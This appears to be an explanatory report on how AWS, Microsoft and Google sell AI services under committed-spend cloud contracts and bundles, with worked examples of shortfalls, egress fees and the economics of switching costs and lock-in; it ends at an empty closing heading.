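# Cloud contracts and customer lock-in for AI services at Amazon, Microsoft and Google

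## The three clouds, the AI they sell and the claim of lock-in

Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the world's three largest cloud computing businesses: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. The industry calls them hyperscalers, after the global scale of their data centres. All three also sell artificial intelligence, mostly to firms that already rent computing from them or pay for their office software, and often under agreements that run for several years. A common argument is that a customer can swap one AI model for another cheaply but cannot easily leave the cloud contract, the services around the model or the software bundle. Another part of the argument is that heavy spending on AI data centres protects these companies from newcomers.

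### What a cloud sells

A cloud provider rents out computing over the internet, so customers need not buy and run the machines themselves. The most basic product is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which consists of processors, storage and networking. Platform as a service (PaaS) provides ready-made services for building and running applications, such as a managed database that the provider patches and backs up. *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), covers these two groups under the name "cloud services". A third group, software as a service (SaaS), is finished software that employees use directly, such as Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace. Amazon has no office suite of comparable importance, so any argument about software bundles concerns Microsoft, and to a lesser degree Google, far more than Amazon Web Services (AWS).

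These products differ in how much they lock customers in. Rented processors are much alike, but a managed database has its own features and interface, so a company that has built an application around one must rewrite part of the application to switch to a rival's.

Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, publishes the most widely quoted estimates of cloud market share. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports its worldwide figures for the third quarter of 2026 as 26% for AWS, 19% for Microsoft and 16% for Google, in a market worth $168 billion that quarter. A year earlier the shares were 29%, 20% and 13%. The three companies' combined share fell only from 62% to 61%, so most of the change was a shift among them. The figures of 28%, 21% and 14% that still circulate are for the last quarter of 2025 and come from Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud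 Revenues to $119 Billion as Growth Rate*.

AWS's sales rose 39% over the year, to $46 billion, but its share fell because the whole market grew 55%. The fall therefore doesn't show that customers are leaving. In a market that has doubled in eight quarters, shares mostly reflect where new spending goes, not whether existing customers can switch providers. The estimates cover IaaS, PaaS and private clouds that a provider hosts, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase*, so they leave out office software. Regional shares can also differ from the worldwide averages. The CMA put AWS and Microsoft at 30–40% each of raw computing in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024, and Google at only 5–10%.

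### Foundation models and the platforms that sell them

A foundation model is a large AI model that many applications can use. The best known are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference, and suppliers usually bill for it by the token, a short piece of text.

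A company can buy inference directly from the model's developer or through a model platform, a cloud service that offers many models under one account. Amazon's platform is Bedrock, Microsoft's is Foundry, and Google's is the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, the successor to Vertex AI. These platforms appeal to customers because they combine a choice of models with the cloud's existing security, compliance and billing, according to *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

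An AWS customer that uses Claude on Bedrock has a single account but two suppliers, and may be satisfied with only one of them. Anthropic is the legal seller, and its terms govern the use of the model. AWS supplies the machines and sends the invoice. Anthropic books the full price as revenue, and AWS collects a fee for the infrastructure plus a fee or revenue share for the distribution.

The three clouds do not all sell the same models. In May 2026, according to the same analysis, AWS and Microsoft each sold Claude and OpenAI's models but not Gemini, while Google sold Gemini and Claude but not OpenAI's models.

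### One request, from question to invoice

Suppose an insurer has built an application for its claims staff and runs it on AWS. A claims handler asks it whether a customer's policy covers a burst pipe in an empty house.

The application must first establish who is asking, so a cloud identity service checks the handler's sign-in and looks up what the handler and the application are allowed to do. For example, they can read household claims but not medical ones, and they can call one approved model. The insurer's own staff wrote these rules in the cloud's format.

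A foundation model contains nothing about this particular policy, so the application next searches the insurer's files, which are kept in the cloud's storage and databases, and retrieves the policy wording and the most recent letters. It combines these with the handler's question and standing instructions that the insurer's engineers have written and tested. The combined text is the prompt.

The application then sends the prompt to Bedrock, which confirms the permission and passes the text to the model. The model returns an answer token by token. Only this step uses the model developer's work, and the insurer is paying for more than that work even here. Anthropic supplies the weights, while Amazon supplies the building, the electricity and the chips. The insurer cannot see that hardware, since customers on Bedrock, as Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put it, "only see tokens".

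Last, a logging service records who made the request, when, which model answered and how many tokens the exchange used. An insurer may need to show those records to an auditor long afterwards. The application saves the answer with the claim, and AWS adds the charge to the monthly bill.

The model handles one step in the chain. The cloud provides identity, storage, logging and billing, while the standing instructions belong to the insurer, although its engineers will have adjusted them to suit one model's behavior. If the insurer bought inference directly from Anthropic, everything except the model could stay in AWS.

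### Three different things people call switching

A switching cost is whatever a customer loses or must spend to change supplier, in money, work, time or risk. Customers are locked in when switching costs keep them with a supplier even though a rival's offer is better. A customer who stays because the product is the best available is not locked in, but looks the same from the outside. Low rates of switching are therefore consistent with lock-in but cannot prove it.

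*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), a draft paper on competition in AI, lists several costs of switching suppliers: months of integration work, staff training, data that is hard to move, security certifications tied to one supplier's technology, and penalties for ending a contract early. AI adds others: prompts that engineers wrote for a particular model, tests they tuned to its behaviour, and datasets they prepared for adjusting it.

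The EU's Data Act of 2023 defines "switching charges" much more narrowly than this. The definition, as given in ERA's *Switching charges*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, excludes standard service fees and early termination penalties. A provider could eliminate its switching charges and still leave most of a customer's switching cost in place.

The legal term does include the egress fee, which Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, describes in its *Cloud services market study final report* as what customers pay to transfer data out of a cloud. A company that leaves for good pays to move its stored data once, but one that uses more than one cloud provider at the same time (multi-cloud) may pay again whenever an application in one cloud needs data from the other. Ofcom also found that providers compete mainly for customers who are moving into the cloud for the first time,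 as one would expect if later moves are expensive.

With AI in the picture, "switching" can refer to three separate moves:

- *Changing model within one cloud.* The insurer's application calls a different model on Bedrock. This may be a newer Claude in place of an older one, or GPT in place of Claude.
- *Changing model supplier.* The insurer stops buying from one developer and starts buying from another. If the same platform sells both, this can happen without any change of cloud. If it does not, the insurer needs an account elsewhere. An AWS customer who wanted Gemini in May 2026 had to go outside Bedrock for it, and would have become a multi-cloud customer by buying it from Google Cloud, without leaving AWS.
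- *Changing cloud.* The insurer moves its applications and data to another provider. It may keep exactly the same model, since all three clouds sold Claude.

The moves overlap, then, but none of them implies another. The table follows the insurer's request through three versions of the decision.

| Part of the request | Different model on Bedrock | New supplier, bought directly | Same model, new cloud |
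|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Small change to the rules | Existing rules stay; the supplier needs its own account | Staff rebuild the rules |
| Stored policies and letters | No change | Files stay; excerpts go out with each prompt | Files move, perhaps with an egress fee |
| Standing instructions and tests | Engineers retest and may rewrite | Engineers retest and may rewrite | Mostly no change |
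| Logs | No change | Records may sit in two places | Staff set up new logging |
| Bill | Same AWS invoice | A second invoice | A new contract, while any old commitment runs on |

Changing a model mostly means reworking instructions and tests, while changing cloud means reworking nearly everything else, so a statistic about one kind of move is poor evidence about the other. A survey in which most firms report having "switched models" could be counting upgrades from one version of Claude to the next, which would not be evidence about leaving AWS. The Data Act's definition of switching doesn't help either. As quoted by Nonkovic in *EU Data Act switching and what it means for cloud providers*, it concerns a move to a different provider's service, so an upgrade inside one cloud account would seem to fall outside it.

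### The argument as three claims

The lock-in argument combines three claims: that customers can easily swap models, that contracts and bundles keep customers in place, and that spending on AI infrastructure protects the companies that benefit. Each claim needs a separate test because any one could be false while the others are true. If models were hard to swap, a customer might follow its preferred model from one cloud to another, and the model developer would have more bargaining power than the cloud provider. If contracts and bundles did little to keep customers in place, easy swapping of models would be a sign of healthy competition. And customers could find it very hard to leave today's clouds even if new companies could easily raise the money to build data centres.

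*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* argues that models are easy to swap because developing them is becoming a commodity business, and competition is shifting to the stage where companies build AI into their operations. Part of its reasoning was that model capabilities had reached a plateau, but that has not proved true in 2026, and the paper's own list of prompts, tests and datasets suggests that swapping takes some work. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues argue nearly the reverse. They hold that access to the most advanced models is the most important difference between platforms, because those models bring in the vast majority of the revenue. Evidence that customers changed cloud, or paid noticeably more, to keep a particular model would support their view.

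The claim about contracts and bundles has official backing. A bundle is several products sold together at one price, or for less than they cost separately. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) attributes apparent "lock-in effects and high switching costs" to both AWS and Azure. Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained* recounts Ofcom's earlier concern that discounts for customers who promise a minimum spend encourage them to stay with a single cloud. AWS disagrees. In ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks ‘deterring European investment and innovation’*, its spokesperson pointed to "healthy competition" and said that European customers had more choice, lower prices and greater flexibility than ever. The CMA also rejected part of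 the claim, finding in 2025 that the minimum-spend agreements did not harm competition, though it objected to egress fees and to Microsoft's software licensing.

The European Commission sees infrastructure spending as strengthening the positions that the two leaders, AWS and Azure, already hold. On 8 December 2026 it designated both as "gatekeepers", companies subject to special duties under the EU's Digital Markets Act. Its reasons included large investments in AI that add to customers' existing difficulty in switching, according to Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*. Amazon said it would go to court, and Microsoft complained that the regulators had ignored Google Cloud's growing power, according to Foo (2026), in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*.

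Microsoft has a point about Google, whose share rose three percentage points in a year. But Google is one of the three big spenders, so its gains show only that the order among the three can change. The companies below them offer better evidence of whether an outsider can get in. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that newer entrants were "causing market disruptions". SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI, held 3% of the market in the third quarter of 2026, and Anthropic and the AI cloud company CoreWeave held 2% each. Dinsdale also expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit, and some to merge.

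## What the contracts say

The lock-in argument concerns committed-spend agreements. In these agreements, a customer promises to spend a minimum amount with a cloud provider over a period of years in return for a percentage discount on its spending, according to the CMA's *Committed spend agreements working paper* (2024), an early document from the UK investigation. Counting a purchase towards that minimum is called drawdown. If the customer has spent less than the minimum when the period ends, it may have to pay the difference, called the shortfall.

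The customer commits only to spending money, not to keeping any particular application in the cloud or using any particular AI model. It therefore matters a great deal which purchases the provider agrees to count toward that commitment.

Some large customers make no such promise. HMRC, the UK's tax authority, bought from AWS for two years from November 2017 under a contract titled *Amazon EC2 Container Service*. The contract put the value at £5 million on a "non-commitment basis", with HMRC billed monthly for what it had used. AWS (2022), a later price document for British public bodies, also lists a Volume Commitment Programme.

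### Amazon's private pricing agreement

AWS puts its discount in a pricing addendum to the customer's main contract. Buyers call the arrangement a private pricing agreement or the Enterprise Discount Program. It runs for one to five years, according to *Reading the AWS EDP Addendum Line by Line* (2026), a guide by the consultancy Cloud Commitment Advisory. The guide is a weak source, but customers have disclosed five-year deals in their own filings.

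Some purchases count toward a customer's minimum spend (drawdown) but don't get the discount. According to the CMA, the discount applies to every AWS service except those on a short published list. Drawdown also includes fees for the listed services, unless the contract excludes them, and "a sizeable portion" of the products that other companies sell on AWS.

Drawdown on an AWS commitment also depends on whether the contract counts spending before or after the discount. In Redress Compliance's *On a $5M AWS commit at a 10 percent discount* (2026), purchases with a list price of $5 million count as either $5 million or $4.5 million. The consultancy reports that most contracts don't specify which measure applies. Elsewhere it treats the after-discount measure as AWS's standard practice, so specialists don't have a settled answer.

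The CMA confirmed that AWS has measures for customers who miss their minimum spend, but it removed the details from the published paper. According to the consultancy Redress Compliance, AWS's public customer agreement lets a customer close its accounts and leave at any time, but the pricing addendum removes that right. It estimates that a customer leaving in the second year of one five-year agreement, with rising minimums and no negotiated exit, would owe $33 million. One documented exit clause, by contrast, lets the customer leave after 24 months, with 180 days' notice, for half of one year's commitment. Redress Compliance also says AWS will lower the annual minimum by 25–40% if the customer sells or closes part of its business. The consultancy sells help with these negotiations, so it has a reason to exaggerate how harsh the standard terms are and how much customers can improve them.

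### The Microsoft Azure Consumption Commitment

Microsoft's main agreement is the Microsoft Azure Consumption Commitment, or MACC. It typically lasts one to three years, according to nOps, a vendor of cloud cost software. Spending on any Azure service counts towards it. According to the CMA, the discount covers all of the customer's eligible Azure spending, including spending above the minimum, if the customer meets the commitment by the end of the period.

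Microsoft's current documentation is unusually clear about shortfalls. Some agreements contain milestones, which are interim targets with their own due dates. Microsoft emails customers warnings 90, 60 and 30 days before a deadline. A customer that misses a milestone or the final total must pay the difference as a shortfall charge. It then receives the same amount as prepayment credit for Azure services, but purchases made with that credit don't count towards its commitment.

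In 2024 the CMA reported that software from other companies counted toward a customer's Azure commitment if a substantial part of it ran on Azure and the customer bought it through Microsoft's online marketplace. The customer's Azure discount did not apply to the purchase.

The drawdown part of that rule still applies. Under Microsoft's *Azure Consumption Commitment Benefit*, the full pretax price of an eligible product counts toward the customer's spending commitment. The product must carry an "Azure benefit eligible" badge, and the customer must buy it through the Azure portal and use the licence only in Azure, not also in its own data centre. According to Microsoft's FAQ, the product must also be eligible on the day of purchase, and the drawdown happens when Microsoft issues the invoice.

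The discount half of the rule the CMA described is harder to check, because Microsoft's current rules don't mention discounts on marketplace purchases. A 2024 version described the reward for meeting a commitment as discounts "on Azure infrastructure", and Microsoft offered nothing comparable for other companies' software. The rule has therefore probably survived, though individual contracts could differ.

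### Google's commitment contracts

The CMA describes Google's agreements as "broadly similar" to those of AWS and Microsoft. Google writes them into an Enterprise Agreement or a Cloud Commitment Agreement. More detail comes from Snap, the owner of Snapchat, which had to disclose its terms when it went public in 2017.

Snap's contract ran for five years from 30 January 2017 and required it to buy at least $400 million of Google's cloud services each year in return for discounts. In each of the first four years, Snap could move up to 15% of that amount to the following year, according to the filing that GeekWire quoted. If it still fell short, it had to pay the difference. It could ask for a lower minimum after a big fall in revenue, according to iTnews' *Snapchat is paying Google $523m a year for cloud infrastructure* (the headline is in Australian dollars).

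Those terms are nearly ten years old, and Snap was an exceptionally large customer, but they show that a minimum can allow some flexibility. Under them, a company with a bad year could put off $60 million of spending without paying for unused services.

### What other customers have signed

Snap also committed to spend $1 billion on AWS by December 2021, Fortune (2017) reported. The annual minimums were $50 million in 2017, then $125 million, $200 million, $275 million and $350 million. Here too, Snap had to pay the difference in any year it fell short. It owed these minimums to AWS as well as those to Google, which its filing described as hosting the vast majority of its computing. A spending commitment therefore doesn't require using a single provider. But Snap had agreed in advance to a sevenfold increase in its annual AWS minimum, even if another cloud was better by 2021.

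A more recent agreement requires Lyft, the American ride-hailing company, to spend at least $562.5 million with AWS between 2026 and 2030, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to Lyft's 2025 accounts. Lyft must spend at least $100 million in each of five periods, which leaves it some choice about when to spend the other $62.5 million. Its payment schedule appears to leave all of that until 2030. Pinterest has a planned commitment of $4 billion through 2031, which Amazon described as the largest infrastructure commitment in Pinterest's history.

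These large commitments have end dates. At the end of 2025, Snap had $3.4 billion of commitments it could not cancel, mainly for hosting and computing, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Most of that falls due within two years. Snap's *Commitments and Contingencies* lists $1.61 billion for 2026 and $1.08 billion for 2027, but only $104 million for 2028. Unless Snap signs new commitments, its contracts will hardly restrict its choice of cloud from 2028, although moving will be as hard as before.

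Customers often sign new terms before the old agreement ends. Snap amended its AWS contract within a year of signing it, and Lyft's current terms also amend an earlier agreement. A customer that keeps extending its agreement this way may always owe the provider something.

### Reservations and free credits

Two other arrangements often appear alongside a spending commitment, and they work differently.

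In a reservation, the customer commits to buying a quantity of one resource instead of spending a sum of money across many. AWS sells Reserved Instances, which are processors booked ahead at a lower price, and Google's version is the Committed Use Discount. Customers can now reserve AI model capacity too. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price page lists a Reserved tier beside Standard, Flex and Priority. Customers on the Reserved tier pay for capacity that AWS sets aside in advance.

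Some single-service deals have their own shortfall clauses. The *AWS Private Pricing Addendum* from DoiT, an AWS reseller, requires the customer to pay if it uses less of the named service than it promised. Under another addendum, for data transfer inside AWS, DoiT charges for the missing quantity at the lowest rate in the customer's quote. A third, for storage, works the same way, according to DoiT. A customer that stores less than it promised cannot cover the shortfall by buying AI services.

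The difference affects whether models are as easy to swap as claimed. If the insurer that runs its claims application on AWS has only a general spending commitment, it is tied to AWS but can still replace Claude with GPT on Bedrock. If it has reserved a year of capacity for Claude, replacing Claude early means paying for capacity it no longer uses.

Providers also give free credits to start-ups and to customers who are moving out of their own data centres. Credits reduce the bill but don't necessarily count towards a customer's minimum spending commitment. Microsoft says that purchases covered by free credits do not reduce an Azure commitment. Prepayment that the customer buys does reduce it, at the time of purchase. In Microsoft's example, a company with a $50,000 commitment prepays $10,000. Its remaining commitment falls to $40,000 at once and does not fall again as it uses the prepayment.

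Credits also make the headline discount misleading. The CMA worked through a contract with a £1 million commitment, a 10% discount and £100,000 of credits. To spend £1 million after a 10% discount, the customer must buy services with a list price of about £1.11 million. The credits are worth another 9% of that, so the real discount is about 19%. (The CMA's sum assumes that drawdown is the amount after the discount, the very point that Redress Compliance finds missing from most contracts.)

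### How the contracts treat AI

Spending on AI counts towards a commitment without a special clause if the provider sells the AI as one of its own cloud services. Spending on any Azure service counts towards an Azure commitment, and spending on most of AWS's own services counts towards an AWS one, so Amazon's Nova models on Bedrock should count just as storage and processors do. Gemini presumably counts towards a Google commitment too, since the CMA considers Google's agreements similar.

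AI was part of these negotiations well before the current boom. An addendum between Snap and Google gave Snap discounts on Google's machine-learning and image-recognition services (Snap, 2019). Snap's earlier *Addendum No. 4 to the Google Cloud Platform License Agreement* (2018) has a clause headed "Inference API".

Use of other developers' models can count toward AWS commitments too. When OpenAI's models arrived on Bedrock in April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) said that customers could apply their use of the models, and of the coding assistant Codex, to existing AWS commitments. Amazon repeated this in its own announcement and presented it as a way to simplify purchasing. OpenAI, however, limited the offer for Codex to "eligible customers", which suggests that some AWS contracts exclude it.

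According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, Claude on Bedrock is legally Anthropic's product, though its terms describe it as "Deployed on AWS". Whether a customer can count it toward its spending commitment therefore depends on which third-party products its contract accepts. On Azure, models that Microsoft bills as an Azure service count automatically, while models that other companies sell through the marketplace need the eligibility badge, as ordinary software does.

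AWS negotiates separate discounts of 8–15% on Bedrock, according to Redress Compliance, but a customer that accepts one may no longer be able to count its Bedrock spending towards its general commitment. It would then get a lower price on AI but have to spend more on other AWS services to meet that commitment.

In general, though, the rules treat rival models on the same platform alike. An AWS customer can switch from Claude to GPT on Bedrock and keep drawing down its commitment. If it buys Gemini from Google, or GPT directly from OpenAI, that spending does not count toward the commitment.

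### A worked example: $1 million short

Suppose a firm has committed to spend $10 million with a cloud provider this year but expects to spend $9 million. It must pay any shortfall in cash and gets nothing in return. The firm also wants to buy $1 million of AI services, which would count towards the commitment if bought through the same provider.

| $ million | No AI | AI through the same cloud | AI bought elsewhere |
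|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud services | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| AI | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shortfall payment | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The firm pays $10 million whether or not it buys the AI from its existing provider, so buying it there costs nothing extra. Buying the same AI from anyone else costs the full $1 million, so a rival would have to charge nothing to match the existing provider.

The example assumes that the AI has the same list price in both places, which is true of OpenAI's models. AWS's notice of their general availability, reposted by HKU SPACE as *OpenAI models and Codex on Amazon Bedrock are now generally available*, gives Bedrock prices that match OpenAI's own. A customer with a shortfall can therefore use these models on Bedrock at no extra cost, whereas OpenAI would charge it full price.

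The effect is powerful, but it applies only to the part of a purchase that fills the gap. If the firm expected to spend $9.4 million, the first $600,000 of AI would cost nothing extra and the remaining $400,000 would cost the normal price. A firm already on course to spend $12 million would pay full price for all of the AI, and apart from any discount, the commitment would give it no reason to prefer one seller over another.

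AI bought to fill a spending shortfall is free only if the money would otherwise have bought nothing useful. If the firm could instead buy $1 million of security software that it needs anyway, and that also counts toward its commitment, then buying AI means paying for the security software later.

Microsoft returns an Azure customer's shortfall charge as credit, but usage covered by that credit doesn't count toward the next milestone. For example, a firm might sign a three-year agreement with a milestone of $10 million each year and use $9 million of Azure each year. In the first year it pays a $1 million charge and receives $1 million of credit. In the second year the credit covers $1 million of its usage, so only $8 million counts and the charge is $2 million. In the third year the credit covers $2 million, so only $7 million counts and the charge is $3 million. The firm has then paid $30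 million for $27 million of services and holds $3 million of credit.

The value of that credit depends on whether the firm stays with Azure. If it stays and can still use the credit, it may get its $3 million back in services, so spending the shortfall on AI would have had a real cost. If it moves to another cloud, the credit is no use to it. Microsoft's rule therefore costs customers more if they leave, and those who plan to leave have the most reason to fill the gap with AI from Azure while the agreement lasts.

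All of this applies to a firm that has already signed. A firm that is still negotiating and knows it wants to buy its AI elsewhere can ask for a minimum of $9 million, perhaps with a smaller discount. The example describes firms that overestimated their needs, and its importance depends on how many there are.

### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can't count those firms from public documents. The contracts are private, and the versions that customers file with the US securities regulator omit the prices. Snap's 2019 addendum with Google names the services that get a discount but leaves out the rates, on the grounds that publishing them would be "competitively harmful". The 2018 addendum omits all the text under "Inference API", so readers can tell that Snap and Google agreed something about inference but not what.

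The $3.4 billion total in Snap's accounts combines hosting, leases and payments to content partners. It doesn't give an amount for each cloud provider, so readers can't tell from it whether Snap is leaning more towards Google or AWS.

The filed contracts are also a skewed sample. A company generally has to disclose a supply contract only when its business depends heavily on it, which is why the known cases are internet companies that run almost everything in the cloud. These companies are large enough to bargain for terms like Snap's 15% carry-over. A mid-sized insurer may have a shorter agreement with a smaller minimum, and perhaps no right to carry any of it over.

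Public contracts also don't show how much providers collect under shortfall clauses; those amounts appear only in the providers' own records. A shortfall clause gives the provider a right to payment, but a provider that wants a customer to renew may prefer to extend the deadline or add the missing amount to a new, larger agreement. If AWS often did that, the $1 million in the example would be more a point for negotiation than a bill, and the AI would no longer be free.

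The missing discount rates may matter most. If a customer moves so much business to a rival that it misses its minimum, it loses the discount on everything it still buys from its current provider, and the rival has to make up for that loss. Without the rate, an outsider cannot tell whether this would take a small price cut or one that no rival could afford.

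## What economic theory predicts

A simple formula gives the price cut a rival needs for a given discount rate. It assumes that the customer can move only part of its business, so it helps to begin with customers who find it costly to move and how suppliers set prices for them.

### Low prices first, higher prices later

The economist Paul Klemperer developed much of the standard theory of switching costs in the 1980s. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, give its simplest version. Two identical suppliers compete for one customer, who will buy one unit now and one later. Neither supplier can promise today what it will charge later, and switching suppliers between the two purchases costs the customer *s*.

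Suppose that each unit costs $100 to supply and that switching costs the customer $30. In the second period, the rival could offer a price of $100, but switching would bring the customer's total to $130, so its current supplier can charge up to $130. Both suppliers know in advance that winning the customer now is worth $30 later, so each is willing to sell the first unit at $30 below cost, and competition drives the first price down to $70. The customer pays $200 over the two periods, the same as it would have paid with no switching cost.

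This customer is locked in and pays 30% above cost in the second period, yet it has lost nothing overall and neither supplier has made a profit. High prices for existing customers are therefore not enough to prove harm. Generous offers to new customers, such as free cloud credits for start-ups, also do not prove that customers are free to leave, because the model predicts fierce competition for new customers when lock-in is strong.

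Farrell and Klemperer think real markets seldom work this well. A low introductory price can attract customers who never buy again. Suppliers may spend their expected profits on marketing instead of lower prices. Customers who can vary how much they buy will buy too much while the price is low and too little afterwards.

If a supplier must charge old and new customers the same price, one with many captive customers loses a lot by cutting its price, so it prices high and leaves new customers to smaller rivals. Klemperer (1987), in *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs*, points out that customers expect a supplier with a larger market share to charge more later, which makes them less responsive to a price cut today. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs probably raise prices and profits on balance, but Cabral (2012) concludes that they make a market more competitive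 if it was already very competitive, and less competitive if it was not.

Large cloud customers negotiate their own discounts, so providers can treat old and new customers differently, as in the simple model. Smaller customers mostly pay published prices, so the version in which old and new customers pay the same price, which is less favorable to customers, fits them better.

Switching costs can help small suppliers enter a market but hinder those that need large scale. A small entrant can do well by serving new customers while the incumbents charge their captive ones high prices. An entrant that needs large scale has to win over existing customers, which is much harder unless the market is growing quickly. The cloud market is still growing fast, so for now an entrant can find plenty of spending that isn't yet locked in.

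*The Economics of the Cloud* (Biglaiser, Crémer and Mantovani, 2024) notes that customers partly choose their own switching costs when they decide how much to rely on a provider's proprietary services. If enough customers keep their systems portable, providers may lower prices for everyone, including customers who did not. Each customer therefore has less reason to pay for portability than the benefit to all customers would justify.

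### A model of the cloud market

*Dynamic Competition in the Cloud* (Biglaiser, Crémer and colleagues, 2026) adapts the two-period model to egress fees. Two providers offer somewhat different services, and customers' needs change between the periods, so some customers would be better off with the other provider in the second period. Each provider sets its first-period price and its egress fee at the start, but sets its second-period price only after customers have chosen a provider.

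Prices again start low and then rise. In one plotted case, moving a customer's data costs the provider 0.2 and the work of switching costs the customer 0.05, in arbitrary units. The formulas then give a first price of 1.05, a second price of 1.35 and an egress fee of 0.70, which is three and a half times the provider's cost of moving the data. One in eight customers switches. Three in eight would switch if customers considered only the real costs of moving.

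In this model, a cap on egress fees leaves customers better off and providers worse off. A cap equal to the cost of moving the data produces the right amount of switching. A ban on the fees can produce too much switching, because customers then ignore a cost that the provider still bears.

Capping egress fees alone may not free cloud customers to switch, because providers can respond in ways that offset the cap. When switching is already a lot of work, a cap can make it profitable for providers to add to that work, for instance by making their tools less compatible. And if providers can fix the prices for both periods in advance, the cap has no effect, because they can recover the lost fee through the other prices. Committed-spend agreements partly fix prices in advance, since they set a percentage discount for years.

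Microsoft supported both of these works on the cloud through grants to the Toulouse School of Economics. The finding that egress fees harm customers runs against Microsoft's interests, though the warnings about regulation favor them. The model also leaves out customers who use more than one cloud and the sale of many services together, which is where discounts on total spending matter most.

### How a discount can protect the whole account

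The CMA divides a customer's demand into sticky demand, which the customer cannot readily move, and contestable demand, which it would be willing and able to place with a rival. A discount on the customer's total spending links the two, because a customer that moves its contestable demand may then pay more for its sticky demand.

Suppose that a customer buys *Q* units from its current provider at a list price of 1, with a discount *d* on all of them. It pays *Q*(1 − *d*). If it moves *w* units to a rival, it misses its commitment and loses the whole discount. The remaining units then cost *Q* − *w*. If the rival offers a discount *r*, the units that moved cost *w*(1 − *r*). The customer pays the same either way when

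*Q* − *w* + *w*(1 − *r*) = *Q*(1 − *d*)

which simplifies to

*r* = *dQ*/*w*

The lost discount is worth *dQ*, and the rival must compensate the customer for it on sales of only *w* units. If the customer can move those units and still meet its commitment, it keeps the discount on the rest, and the rival only has to match *d*.

In the CMA's 2024 example, a customer needs 100 units at £1 each, 75 of which it can't easily move to another provider. Its current provider offers 2% off every unit if the customer commits to buying at least 95.

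| Units the rival wins | Discount the rival must offer on each |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 2% |
| 6 | 33% |
| 15 | 13% |
| 25 | 8% |

A customer that buys a sixth unit from the rival loses its 2% discount on everything it still buys from the incumbent, so the rival must offer its largest discount to win six units. The required discount then falls as the rival spreads the compensation over more units. But even a rival that wins all 25 contestable units must offer 8%, four times the incumbent's discount. This minimum always equals the incumbent's discount divided by the contestable share of demand, here 2% divided by a quarter.

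Whether 8% is too much depends on the rival's costs. A rival whose costs are 93p a unit would lose money at a price of 92p. One whose costs are 91p could make a profit of 25p by selling all 25 contestable units at 92p, but it would choose to stay small because it would make 35p by selling only five at 98p.

### The same arithmetic for AI

Suppose a company plans to spend $10 million with its cloud provider, measured at list prices, and gets a 10% discount. It could readily buy $2 million of that, its inference, elsewhere, but the other $8 million is hard to move. If the company has committed to the full $10 million, it loses its $1 million discount by moving the inference, so a rival must offer 50% off list prices to win that business.

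If the commitment is only $7 million, the company can move all of the inference and still spend $8 million with its old provider. It keeps its existing discount, so the rival needs to offer a discount of only 10%.

| Commitment, at list prices | Discount needed to win $1 million of inference | Discount needed to win $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 100% | 50% |
| $9 million | 10% | 50% |
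| $7 million | 10% | 10% |

The discount and the amount of movable AI are the same in every row. Only the slack changes, which is the gap between the company's expected and committed spending. With no slack, a small trial is the hardest business for a rival to win, because it would have to provide $1 million of inference free. Companies usually try a new supplier on a small scale first, so a tight commitment could keep a rival out before it can show that its service is better.

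The rule applies to a customer that loses its discount. A customer that would also owe a shortfall payment, like the firm in the earlier example that was $1 million short, is even harder to win.

The rule also assumes that the two services are equally good. A company that much prefers the rival's model may accept a smaller discount, or none. The obstacle applies only to sellers outside the cloud account. Replacing Claude with GPT on Bedrock moves no spending away from the commitment if both models count towards it, so *w* is zero. A company can therefore find it easy to switch models but hard to move its AI spending to another provider.

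### Bundles

A discount on a software bundle works the same way. Suppose an office suite costs $50 a month and its AI assistant costs $20, but the two together cost $56, which is 20% off the combined price of $70. A customer that needs the suite can add the assistant for $6. A rival with an equally good assistant must match that $6, which is 70% below $20. The formula gives the same discount (0.2 × 70 ÷ 20 = 70%).

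A well-known objection to the idea that a seller would bundle to exclude rivals is that it would gain nothing by doing so. A company that controls the suite can already charge as much as customers will pay for it. If it makes customers take an assistant they like less than a rival's, they will pay less for the package.

Michael Whinston's *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (1990) shows how selling two products only as a bundle can keep a rival out of a market. Suppose a seller commits to selling its software suite and its AI assistant only together. It then loses the profit on the suite as well whenever a customer chooses a rival's assistant, so it will cut its price a long way to keep customers. A rival that foresees this and has large fixed costs may decide that the market is not worth entering. The seller must be unable to go back to selling the suite separately once a rival has entered,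 because otherwise the threat of deep price cuts would not be credible.

Barry Nalebuff's *Bundling as an Entry Barrier* (2004) looks at a company with market power in two products. Bundling lets it defend both without setting a low price for each. A rival that sells only one of them is left mainly with the customers who care little about the other. Biglaiser and colleagues cite both papers for the general point that a dominant seller of several products can use bundling to shut out a rival that has only one.

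AI developers have large fixed costs, since training a model is expensive no matter how few people use it. But a developer that loses office-software customers can still recover those costs from programmers, consumers and buyers on rival clouds. A bundle excludes a rival in Whinston's sense only if it covers enough of the rival's possible sales to make its whole business, or at least its office product, unprofitable.

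### Why would a customer agree?

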